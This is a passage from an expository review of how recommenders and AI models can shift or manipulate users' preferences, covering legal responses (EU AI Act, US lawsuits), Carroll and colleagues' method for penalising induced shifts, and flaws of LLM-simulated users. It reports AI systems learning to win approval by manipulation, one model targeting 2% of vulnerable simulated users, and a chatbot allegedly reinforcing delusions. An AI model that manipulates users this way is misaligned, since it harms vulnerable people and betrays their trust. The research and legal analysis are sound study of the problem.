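This reply shows that engineers can keep some control over incentives, because they can stop training from favouring a route to a higher score once they have identified it. It leaves Premise 1 intact. Engineers still have to decide what is delicate, observe it at least partly, and estimate how it would have developed otherwise. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't provide that estimate, so engineers also need a simulation or further assumptions about how users change.

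### Reply 2: an effect someone warned of is foreseen

A designer may expect an effect without intending it. Other effects are foreseeable, although nobody at the company thought of them, and some can't be foreseen. The argument from premises 1 to 3 shows only that good intentions don't guarantee good effects, so a company that ignored a warning can't use it as an excuse.

Carroll and colleagues stress that talking about a system's intent does not absolve its designers. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, if they aim at some result and are reckless about how they get it. A company that trains an assistant to win approval and never checks how the assistant does so arguably fits that description.

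Published research has also made it hard for a developer who trains on users' thumbs-ups to call this kind of harm unforeseeable. Krueger and colleagues described hidden incentives in 2020, and in 2024 Williams and colleagues showed a model learning to target 2% of its simulated users.

Still, a warning that some users may become dependent doesn't identify those users or predict how strongly a given version will affect them. Large companies also receive many warnings, and in hindsight it is easy to pick out the one that came true. A general warning is not a prediction, though it is a reason to hold the company responsible, including for investigating the risk.

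### Reply 3: experiments can isolate effects

The X experiment measured how switching on an algorithmic feed affected political opinions, and its result would be the same whatever X's owners had wanted. Random assignment lets researchers study effects without determining anyone's intent. It also addresses much of Ashton and Franklin's worry, especially if researchers ask both groups to make choices outside the system.

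This reply shows that effects can be measured, within limits. An experiment measures the average effect of one version over one period, and only after somebody has built that version. Carroll and colleagues divide studies by whether the system and its users are real or simulated. The most realistic combination, real people using a deployed system, usually requires the owner's cooperation. Owners have little reason to cooperate, since clear evidence of manipulation would damage them, and executives may also withhold funding from their own researchers. Experiments designed to manipulate people also raise ethical problems. So conclusion 5 holds as a claim about what a designer can infer from the aim and the objective alone, but not as a claim that the effects are unknowable.

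### The European Union's ban

Laws can also differ on whether they judge conduct by its intent or its effect. Carroll and colleagues note that the United States requires intent for conduct to count as market manipulation, while the United Kingdom does not.

The European Union's AI Act covers both intent and effect in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. The article bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. For the ban to apply, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's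 *Recital 29* gives harm to physical or psychological health, or to financial interests, as examples.

The original proposal for the EU AI Act covered only intended distortion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text also bans distortion that is merely an effect. But the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, emphasises in *Prohibited practices* that all the conditions must be met. A harmful effect is not enough, because the system must also use one of the listed techniques, and the word "purposefully" makes intent relevant again.

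The EU AI Act bans certain "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and how far the word "purposefully" narrows the ban depends on whose purpose counts. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, connect the word to intent in a system, which separates incidental manipulation from a systematic pattern. The law firm HOLLA, in *The AI Act explained*, says that the ban also applies when a system learns manipulative techniques as an unintended result of its training data. On that reading, the ban could cover an assistant that had learned to encourage vulnerable users' addictions, even if nobody had wanted it to do so.

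The article would not cover a feed that slowly made someone fonder of cycling, because no significant harm would follow. It refers to behaviour and decisions, so even an unwelcome change in preferences would matter only if it led to a harmful decision. To show that people would have decided otherwise, a regulator needs a baseline, as a researcher does when measuring how far a system has shifted preferences.

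### American lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports their argument that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young users go further than those of many competitors.

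The suits rest on state consumer protection laws, Phillips (2026) reports in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*. Carroll and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Lauren Willis, explain that most American law on deceptive trade practices does not require proof of intent, but courts still treat it as key evidence. The word "engineered" may therefore matter a good deal. If ChatGPT became agreeable because OpenAI trained it partly on users' approval, the states may find it easier to show what the company knew than what it wanted. Florida took that approach in a suit it filed in June, and its Attorney General's announcement alleges that OpenAI ignored internal and external safety warnings.

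Willis also warns that personalised messages are hard to judge by their effect on a reasonable person, since the company may have tailored each one to one person at one moment. The company may not be able to recover what each user saw.

Two cases about addictive design on social media have already reached judgment. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their apps compulsively as a child. This Was News' *News on March 26, 2026* (2026), summarising an NPR report, says the jury concluded that the companies had deliberately designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive and were aware of it. The jury also had to decide whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in the woman's difficulties, though not necessarily the only cause. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*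 (2026) reports that in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July.

In the first phase of the other case, in New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that the jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. In the second phase, a judge ruled in August that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. Meta said it would appeal.

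The nuisance ruling relied heavily on effects. According to *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the judge compared the harm to pollution and found that Meta's platforms substantially contributed to it. The judge held Meta responsible even though teenagers' poor mental health also has other causes.

The judge had less power over the software that contributed to those effects. The order capped the hours people under 17 can spend on Meta's platforms and limited how chatbots can interact with children. But News From The States reports that the judge repeatedly cited the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, in declining to order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains in a briefing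 that the state had tried to avoid that shield by suing over how Meta designs its products, not over what users publish. That was enough to establish liability, but not to get the recommendation algorithm changed.

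## Predicting preference change with a model learned from past data

Experiments and lawsuits deal with systems that people have already used, but a company choosing between designs before release needs a forecast of how each one would change its users. Drift models such as the one by Kalimeris and colleagues can supply forecasts, but researchers wrote their equations by hand, and different equations gave different outcomes. In 2022, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed using records of past behaviour to learn how preferences change. Their paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describes how to build a user model from these records, score the changes it predicts, and train a recommender that avoids large ones.

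### From logs to a forecast

The method starts with logs of what a recommender showed each user and what the user picked. These logs don't record users' preferences, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues need two assumptions to infer them.

As in the drift model of Kalimeris and colleagues, a list of numbers, u, represents a user's preferences, and a second list of the same length, x, represents an item. The item's value to the user is uᵀx, the sum of the products of matching entries. In the paper's tests, users and items are points on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user at the same point, 0 to a user a quarter-turn away and −1 to a user at the opposite point.

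The other assumption is a choice model, a formula that turns values into picks. The paper uses the logit rule, in which the chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the list times e^(βv), where v is the item's value to the user and β measures how consistently she picks what she values. Suppose half of a list is cycling, worth 1 to her, and half is football, worth 0. She picks cycling 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 4.

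The forecast takes five steps:

1. A neural network reads a user's history (every list and pick so far) and outputs a belief about her next preferences, which is a probability for each set of preferences she might have.
2. The choice model turns this belief and the next list into a probability for each possible pick. Training adjusts the network to make the user's actual pick more probable.
3. To try out a new policy, the program takes a user's history, generates the next list with that policy, and draws a pick at random from the predicted probabilities.
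4. It adds the imaginary list and pick to her history and repeats step 3 until it reaches the chosen date.
5. It simulates many such futures for every user and averages the resulting beliefs.

For example, the network may assign a 70% chance to a woman being a cycling fan and 30% to her being a football fan. With the values above and β = 1, a cycling fan picks cycling 73% of the time and a football fan picks it 27% of the time, so the predicted chance that she picks cycling is 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27%, or about 59%. If she does pick it, training shifts the network's estimate towards her being a cycling fan.

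Because the network learns only from picks, it can predict them well even when its belief about the user's preferences is wrong. A woman who likes both sports but values cycling 0.37 more would also have a 59% chance of picking cycling. Her later picks might distinguish the two cases, but the paper acknowledges that the correct belief may be impossible to identify. It reports no problems from this in its tests.

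These forecasts begin with users as they are now, after earlier recommendations may have changed them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and a third to simulate how those preferences would develop. The program can then estimate what she would like today if she had seen a different feed from the start, which is the kind of baseline needed to measure how much the actual feed changed her preferences.

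### Safe shifts and penalised training

A company can't tell from a forecast of changed preferences alone whether to worry. The paper names a few "safe shifts" that are presumed not to be especially harmful and flags any policy that takes users far from them, which avoids the need to define good and bad changes.

For each item a user picks under the policy, the program calculates the item's value by her preferences at that moment and subtracts its value by the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. It adds up these differences over time to get the policy's distance from the safe shift. Suppose a feed has moved a user's preferences from 130° on the circle to 270°, and she picks an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 by her current preferences but −0.77 by her old ones, so this pick adds 1.77 to the distance.

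The simplest safe shift is no shift at all, which means comparing the user's preferences with her initial ones. This penalises even changes that she would have gone through without the system, so the paper adds "natural preference shifts", the changes that would occur if the recommender chose at random. The ideal comparison would be with someone who could see the whole catalogue and fully control how her tastes developed, but no such data exist. Random lists at least remove the influence of the policy's selections. They are only a computable stand-in for having no recommender, and a later section discusses whether they also provide a good moral standard.

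A company can then train a recommender to maximise engagement minus a penalty for each distance, using the learned user model in place of real people. Each distance includes engagement, so the formula reduces to a weighted sum of three values for every pick: its value under the user's current preferences, under her initial preferences, and under the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. The experiments weight the three equally.

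Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that Farquhar and colleagues also used random recommendations as a default. Farquhar's method, however, excludes any gain that depends on having changed the user, whereas penalised training still counts it. If the three measures are weighted equally, a recommendation worth 1 to the changed user and 0 by both baselines scores 1 in total, while one worth 0.3 by all three measures scores only 0.9. The system would therefore still score higher by changing the user.

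*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes fixed limits on preference change. One caps the total divergence between a user's expected preferences under the system and under a reference policy, and another caps the change in any single step. The limits apply even when exceeding them would greatly increase engagement. But enforcing the cap on total divergence requires estimating that divergence, and if the user model underestimates it, the system could exceed the cap unnoticed.

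### A test on invented users

Nobody can observe a real person's true preferences to check a forecast, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They adapted an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes and tend to prefer tastes that are easy to satisfy. Each simulated user expects her next feed to exaggerate the current one. If the current feed is 60% cycling and 40% football, she expects about 77% cycling next time. Her tastes then tend to move towards what she expects to see, although her existing tastes count for more.

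The users started near 130° on the circle. The experimenters set β, the consistency of users' choices, to peak at 4 around 270°, with a smaller peak of 1 at 80°. A recommender could therefore earn more engagement by moving users to 270°, where they would reliably pick what they valued. Under random recommendations, users tended to drift towards 80° instead.

The experimenters trained four recommenders by reinforcement learning. The myopic ones had a discount factor of 0 and the long-horizon ones 0.99. The table gives the total value of users' picks, averaged over 1,000 runs. (The published totals here and in the next table differ from the sums of the rows by up to 0.03.)

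| Value of picks by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one and moved users strongly towards 270°. Users' eventual choices had roughly no value by their initial preferences. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less.

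The penalised long-horizon system had the highest total, as expected, since it was trained to maximise that total. The engagement results are more informative. Its engagement was 30% lower than the unpenalised long-horizon system's and 8% lower than the ordinary myopic system's. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

The penalised system's picks also scored higher under users' initial preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28). This made the "distance" from the initial preferences negative, so the system received credit for serving tastes that users no longer fully held. According to the paper, a system trained on this measure alone would actively try to keep people's preferences fixed.

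### Estimated and true scores

The four recommenders in that test learned by interacting with the simulated users, and the experimenters scored them using the true equations for how tastes changed. A company would have only its logs, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues generated 10,000 logs of ten steps each, trained the user model on 7,500 of them and checked it on the rest. The model predicted users' next preferences about as well as a program given the true equations. It also forecast well how the tastes of 1,000 users would develop under random recommendations, a policy that had not produced any of the logs.

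They then trained long-horizon recommenders on the learned user model alone and scored each one twice, once with the learned model and once with the true equations.

| Value of picks by | Unpenalised, estimated | Unpenalised, true | Penalised, estimated | Penalised, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
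| Preferences under random recommendations | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Total | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

For the unpenalised system, the estimated total was more than twice the true one. The estimate of engagement was nearly right. About 3.3 of the 3.8 points of error came from the comparison with random recommendations, where the estimate had the wrong sign. The learned model predicted that users with a random feed would mildly like the items this system led people to pick, but those users would actually have disliked them.

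After release, a company can compare a user model's predicted picks with users' real ones, but it can't observe what the same users would have preferred after a random feed. The model could therefore predict picks accurately and still badly underestimate how far a recommender had shifted its users' preferences.

The estimate of engagement was less accurate for the unpenalised system that had learned directly from the simulated users, at 5.58 when the true figure was 7.49. The total was again too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. In both cases the learned model made the more manipulative system look safer than it was.

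As the paper emphasises, the learned model scored the penalised system above the unpenalised one under both kinds of training. That was a fairly easy test, because the true gaps were about 10 and 12 points. The two penalised systems were much closer, with true totals of 16.05 and 15.52, and the learned model put them in the wrong order, at 14.87 and 15.15. An error of 3.8 points is also larger than the true gap between the ordinary myopic and long-horizon systems in the first test. Estimates this rough can help a company reject a very bad design, but they are less useful for choosing between two similar versions of a feed.

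### How much rests on the choice model

Armstrong and Mindermann's formal result implies that inferring preferences from choices requires some assumption about how people choose. Suppose a user picks cycling over football 73% of the time, and β measures how reliably she picks the option she values more. If β is 1, she values cycling 1 point more than football, but if β is 4, she values it only a quarter of a point more. The paper considers learning the choice model from the data too, but the standard method would require that users' internal states change linearly and that the number of variables needed to describe those states is known.

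Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong values of β. Predictions remained close to the best possible, though larger errors made them worse. Larger errors also worsened predictions of users' picks, which a company can observe, so it could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts those picks best. But in this test only the formula's settings were wrong, and real people may not follow the formula at all. The simulated users had to pick something from every list, whereas real users can close the app. And if a clip starts by itself and the user lets it run, that counts as a sign of taste under the logit rule.

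Research on film ratings suggests that no single rule for how users choose among recommendations fits everyone. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, simulated 2,461 users of the film site MovieLens over two years, using 14 choice rules and five recommendation algorithms, and compared the mix of genres in each simulated history with the real one. With one common algorithm, the most successful rule fit only 25.8% of users best. Under that rule, the chance that a user picks an item falls steeply further down the list. With another algorithm, giving each user the rule that had fit them best improved the match only from 0.873 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect.

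These rules depend mainly on an item's rank or popularity, so the study does not directly test the logit rule. The real users also weren't choosing from the simulated lists. A simulation can score well on genres and still predict individual choices poorly. Even in the best combination, only about 4% of the 30-day periods included a film that the simulated user picked and the real user rated. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, a related study of children's music listening, Ungruh and colleagues also question whether such behavioural assumptions reliably simulate long-term taste.

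### What ordinary logs leave out

Even a good choice model can't make up for logs in which everyone saw only what the system expected them to like. If the system shows cycling content only to cycling fans, the data contain no examples of how an indifferent user responds to months of it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues hope that real logs will come from many different policies, since companies often change their systems. Their own test data were unusually helpful in this respect, because none came from a feed that adapted to the user. Half the logs came from lists concentrated on randomly chosen kinds of content, and the other half came mostly from lists that covered the whole catalogue evenly.

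Some real logs include random recommendations. KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, contains lists in which the app replaced one video with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos under the app's usual selection and under random selection. On average, people watched 34% of a video chosen in the usual way, but 13% of one inserted at random. Most of this gap remained when the researchers compared responses to the same video, so it did not come mainly from the app showing better videos more often.

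A user model trained only on ordinary recommendations could therefore greatly overestimate how well people would respond to random ones. KuaiRand helps correct this, but only for isolated videos, because its random items appeared one at a time in otherwise normal lists. It can't show how anyone's tastes would develop over months of random recommendations. To estimate natural preference shifts, a model would have to extrapolate from these single videos to an entirely random feed, which none of these users had experienced.

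Many logs lack more basic information. The news-app data behind *When Exposure Is Not Attention* do not include every article readers could have seen. Readers could revise their stated interests, but the available records keep only the latest version, so researchers can't compare it with earlier ones. *UserArena* (2026) reports that existing datasets rarely record both what people see and what they do throughout long sessions.

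*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that many AI systems already choose content partly at random. It proposes recording two more facts about each choice, which would turn routine interactions into small experiments. A company could then learn more about the effects of particular kinds of content without running a special trial. To learn about preferences, it would also have to follow people long enough to see whether their later choices changed.

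### Attempts on real data

No study published by late 2026 appears to have used this method to estimate from real logs how a system changes its users' preferences. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites one other model that learns about changing preferences from data, but notes that this model deals mainly with changes caused by outside events, not by the recommendations.

Netflix has come closest. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US users. Its model is structured much like the one from 2022. A neural network estimates each person's current preferences from their viewing history, and a logit rule converts these into the probability that they watch each of about 7,000 titles, or nothing. The model adds a bonus to a title's value when Netflix recommends it, which is meant to separate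 the effect of the recommendation from the viewer's existing taste.

Zielnicki and colleagues then simulated replacing the current recommender. In the simulations, engagement fell by 16% with random recommendations and by 12% when everyone was recommended the most popular titles. They also ran a five-week randomised experiment with about a million users in each of eight groups, making some kinds of title more prominent and others less so. When titles became less prominent, the model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated with the experimental results at 0.86.

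This shows that a learned user model can predict how real people's viewing changes when their recommendations change. But the published results cover only engagement and the variety of what people watch, not how far tastes under the current system differ from tastes under a random one. Someone who watches a second crime drama may have acquired a taste for them from the first, or may have liked them all along. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations.

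They also expect the true losses from replacing the current system to be larger than estimated, because users would trust the recommendations less. This loss of trust is also a problem for the random baseline. In the 2022 simulation, users kept choosing from random lists at every step, but real viewers might start ignoring the lists, and their tastes would then develop in response to something else.

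Other recent work measures change in real user histories without establishing its cause. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 sustained interests in a record of about a million actions. In 77% of cases people kept returning to the same category, and in 13% their interest faded. A feed that kept showing people the same category could explain why they returned to it, even if their taste for it had not grown. *MEMOIR* (2026) found that the categories and ratings in people's Amazon reviews commonly change over time, but did not estimate how much Amazon's recommendations contributed.

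A user's logged behavior may change even if her tastes have not. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform altered the amount of celebrity content in people's feeds for a week. The paper attributes lasting changes in those feeds to the recommender, which had updated its estimate of what each person liked. A user model trained on clicks could wrongly infer a change in taste when only the recommender's estimate had changed, unless the log also recorded what each person was shown and the model accounted for it.

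## Simulated users built from language models

A user model fitted to logs has little data for predicting how users will respond to something they have never seen, such as an assistant with a new manner. A language model can respond to almost any text, so researchers now often prompt one to play the user. Williams and colleagues used such simulated users to supply training reward. Companies can also use them to test a design before release, but the results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated users behave like real ones.

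### From equations to role play

In older simulations of recommenders, researchers wrote the users' reactions by hand. Krueger and colleagues did this for their toy news site, where each article is represented only by its type. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) describes early simulated users that learned from yes-or-no feedback, and later ones that handled ordinary language but mostly still chose from preset answers.

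A language model can process the article itself and write any reply. But its assumptions are harder to inspect because they come from its training, whereas someone who writes an equation for how tastes drift knows what she has assumed.

A simulated user is mostly a prompt containing a profile (perhaps age, job and interests), a memory of what has happened so far and, in many tests of assistants, a goal such as changing a flight. A program passes messages or feed items to the language model, adds its response to the memory, and repeats. At the end, the program computes an outcome, such as the number of likes or whether the assistant changed the flight. For example, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares an unmodified feed with four altered ones. Each simulated user sees 40 posts at each of 20 steps and can like, comment, repost or follow.

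Some designs also let the users' tastes change. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user one profile based on her history before the simulation and another for what has changed since. A short-term memory holds her latest interactions, and a long-term memory holds all of them for periodic review. The designers decide when reviews happen, but the language model's output determines how much the tastes change.

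### How SocioVerse2 runs and branches

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general system for such experiments. The system can draw on synthetic profiles and about 10 million profiles of real users of X and RedNote, a Chinese social network. A researcher specifies the mix of people she needs, such as a country's distribution of age and education, and the system samples profiles and reweights them to match. If an attribute is missing, the system generates it from the others.

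Each step of a run then has five phases:

1. Scheduled events and news take effect.
2. Each simulated person receives the part of the environment that would reach her, such as national news and posts from her network.
3. A language model receives her profile, these observations and her recent actions (the last eight steps by default), and returns an action with a reason. In some studies, a fixed rule makes some or all of the decisions instead.
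4. The program applies everyone's actions together, which changes what people will see next.
5. It records each action and the study's measurements.

To compare two policies, a researcher can split a simulation partway through. Suppose a run of eight steps forks after step 4. The program replays the recorded actions for the first four steps without calling the language model again, so both branches reach the same point with the same memories. One branch continues as before, while the other gets a media campaign at step 5. The language model generates new actions in both branches from step 5 onwards, and the difference in the outcome is the estimated effect of the campaign.

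Researchers can also use simulated users to test changes to a feed. In a simulation of the MeToo movement, they tried showing users opposing opinions, showing them neutral ones, and opening public hashtag spaces. All three made what users wrote less similar to what they read, and the hashtag spaces did so with the least toxicity.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute any difference between the branches after the fork to the intervention alone. This is true only on average, because a language model's random sampling can also make the branches differ. Researchers therefore have to run both branches several times and compare the averages.

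### Tests against real opinions

The system's opinion study covers three American movements: MeToo, the dispute over *Roe v. Wade*, and Black Lives Matter. For each one, the researchers simulated 1,000 real participants over seven days, using a language model for the 300 most influential and active people and equations for the rest. The best hybrid versions correlated with the real course of opinion at 0.72, 0.76 and 0.61 respectively, compared with 0.48, 0.73 and 0.45 for the best versions that used equations alone.

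Those figures come from picking the best of five sets of equations after seeing the results. The set that did best for MeToo and Black Lives Matter reached only 0.43 for *Roe*, and a company making a forecast wouldn't know which set to choose. All three events were also widely covered, so the language model's training data probably included accounts of them.

The simulated people took the same stance as their real counterparts in 90–97% of cases, but their F1 score, which penalises missing rarer answers, was only 0.34 to 0.37. The simulated MeToo users scored 0.34. Always guessing the most common stance in the MeToo data would be right 96.8% of the time and, if the F1 score gives the three possible stances equal weight, would score 0.33.

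A "digital twin" is a more ambitious simulation, meant to answer as one particular person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

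| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond demographics, though they helped somewhat to tell people apart. The twins did little better at estimating averages. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people.

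Earlier results looked much better. One team built twins from two-hour interviews and reported that the twins predicted the interviewees' answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the interviewees reproduced their own answers later. Peng and colleagues point out that the data are not public and that it is unclear how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

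Forecasting an induced shift means estimating the difference between users' answers with and without the influence. Simulated answers can each be close to the real ones and still give a badly wrong estimate of that difference. For example, if a message raises real support for a policy from 50 to 52 out of 100, a simulation might give 49 without the message and 54 with it. Each answer is within 2 points of the real one, but the estimated effect is 5 points instead of 2.

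Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three small language models with simple regressions, using data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment had tested 11 ways of changing people's beliefs, policy support and actions on climate change. The language models predicted individual answers with an average error of 24–26 percentage points, about as well as the regressions fitted to the human data (23–24). But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions.

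Choosing the simulation that best matches individual answers could make its predictions of effects less accurate. When the researchers added examples from similar respondents to the prompt, individual answers became more accurate, but errors in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. For one model, the error in the predicted effect on people's actions rose from 8 to 44 points. Actions were especially hard to predict because the models tied them too closely to attitudes. The correlation between climate beliefs and actions was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 in one model's basic simulation, so a simulated person who changed her mind was too likely to change her behaviour.

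Interaction adds another source of error. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 30 tests from classic social experiments. The best model had a net score of 0.847 when asked directly which way an intervention would push the outcome, but only 0.453 when it had to play the participants. Simulations with longer causal chains tended to do worse.

One of their proofs shows how this can happen even if each individual's choices look right. Two players each pick 0 or 1 at random. In the second round, the first player repeats her pick, and the second player may or may not see it before choosing. Real people who see her pick copy it, while simulated people pick the other number. Each player still picks 1 half the time, so checking players individually finds no error. But showing the pick raises agreement from 50% to 100% among the real players and lowers it from 50% to 0% among the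 simulated ones. A feed and its user also respond to each other, so checking a simulated user's clicks one at a time could miss the same kind of error.

### Too polite and too alike

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same assistant. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. About 49% of the GPT-4o simulator's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages. People also complained more and left out details the assistant needed. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators.

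GPT-5.1 also rated the conversations higher overall than people did, by 18% of the scale. A test that relies on such ratings could miss people tiring of an assistant, as they did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that groups of simulated users often drift towards consensus in simulated social media disputes, where real users would stay divided.

Simulated people are also too alike. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of real customers' messages, and the digital twins' answers varied less than their human counterparts'. This can make targeted harm harder to detect. Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to exploit just 2% of its users, and a thousand simulated users with similar, sensible reactions would probably never trigger that behaviour.

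Language models simulate minority users less accurately than the average user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. Specifying an identity in the prompt may produce a stereotype instead. In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which GPT-4, told to be a Black woman, used openings such as "Hey girl!"

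A language model's prior knowledge can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that six language models correctly inferred the purpose of a simulation from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. A model that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce the published result without simulating the process behind it. New or unpublished studies, like those Peng and colleagues ran, are therefore a fairer test than classic ones.

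More capable models do not reliably solve these problems. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its realism. Four models trained specifically to imitate people did not close the gap with real users either. In a small trial, instructions based on the study's findings made some behaviors more humanlike but lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

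### How simulated minds change

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing preference change. In the original experiment, people rated how far they believed a political statement, saw other people's ratings, and could revise their own. Twelve language models then played 341 of these people, using their demographics and personality scores. The models generally changed their ratings more than people did, and who changed in the simulation correlated only weakly with who changed in reality. In 11 of the 12 models, changes also followed the surrounding opinions more closely than people's did. The models were better at predicting which people a participant would choose to follow. All of them were openly available models working from modest profiles, so a larger model with richer information might do better.

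Simulated users' interests can also change unrealistically over time. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compares the topics in people's activity on consecutive days, where 0 means the same topics and 1 means no overlap. The average was 0.63 for real users and 0.17 for an existing set of synthetic users. The synthetic users' interests stayed fixed for a while and then changed abruptly. Daily topics also depend on what people happen to see, so these figures don't measure preferences directly. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) also found sudden changes of opinion among simulated users, but it compared them with a standard mathematical model rather than with people.

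Designers often give a simulated user an activity level, which is meant to determine only how long she browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) shows that the activity level also affects which items she likes, and so distorts her reported satisfaction. Two simulated groups could therefore appear to have different tastes when the researcher had changed only their activity level.

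### Labels that give away the ending

Testers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who becomes frustrated while booking a flight. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common way of doing this introduces bias. Engineers collect conversations with an existing assistant, have a language model label each complete conversation, and train a simulator to write user messages that fit the label. But the label partly reflects what the old assistant did. If people lost patience because its answers were bad, the simulator may produce the same frustration even when a new assistant answers perfectly.

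Suppose an assistant can recommend one of two items. Customers buy the first 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations are labelled "purchase". A new assistant that always recommends the first item would succeed 80% of the time with real customers. But the simulator chooses the label at the old rate before the conversation begins and makes the customer act accordingly, so the simulated success rate is still 50%. A simulator with labels such as "came to love cycling" could likewise predict as many converts for a new feed as the old one produced.

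The bias also compounds when the new assistant behaves differently from the old one. Tennenholtz and colleagues measure the mismatch as the probability of a real user producing a given series of messages, divided by the probability of the simulator producing them. They prove that if every turn contributes at least η, the variance of this ratio is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1 after T turns. With η = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.1 after one turn and about 1.6 after ten.

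They propose three changes to training, which engineers can combine:

- Use only labels for traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience.
- Update the user's state, such as her mood or intention, at every turn, using only the conversation so far.
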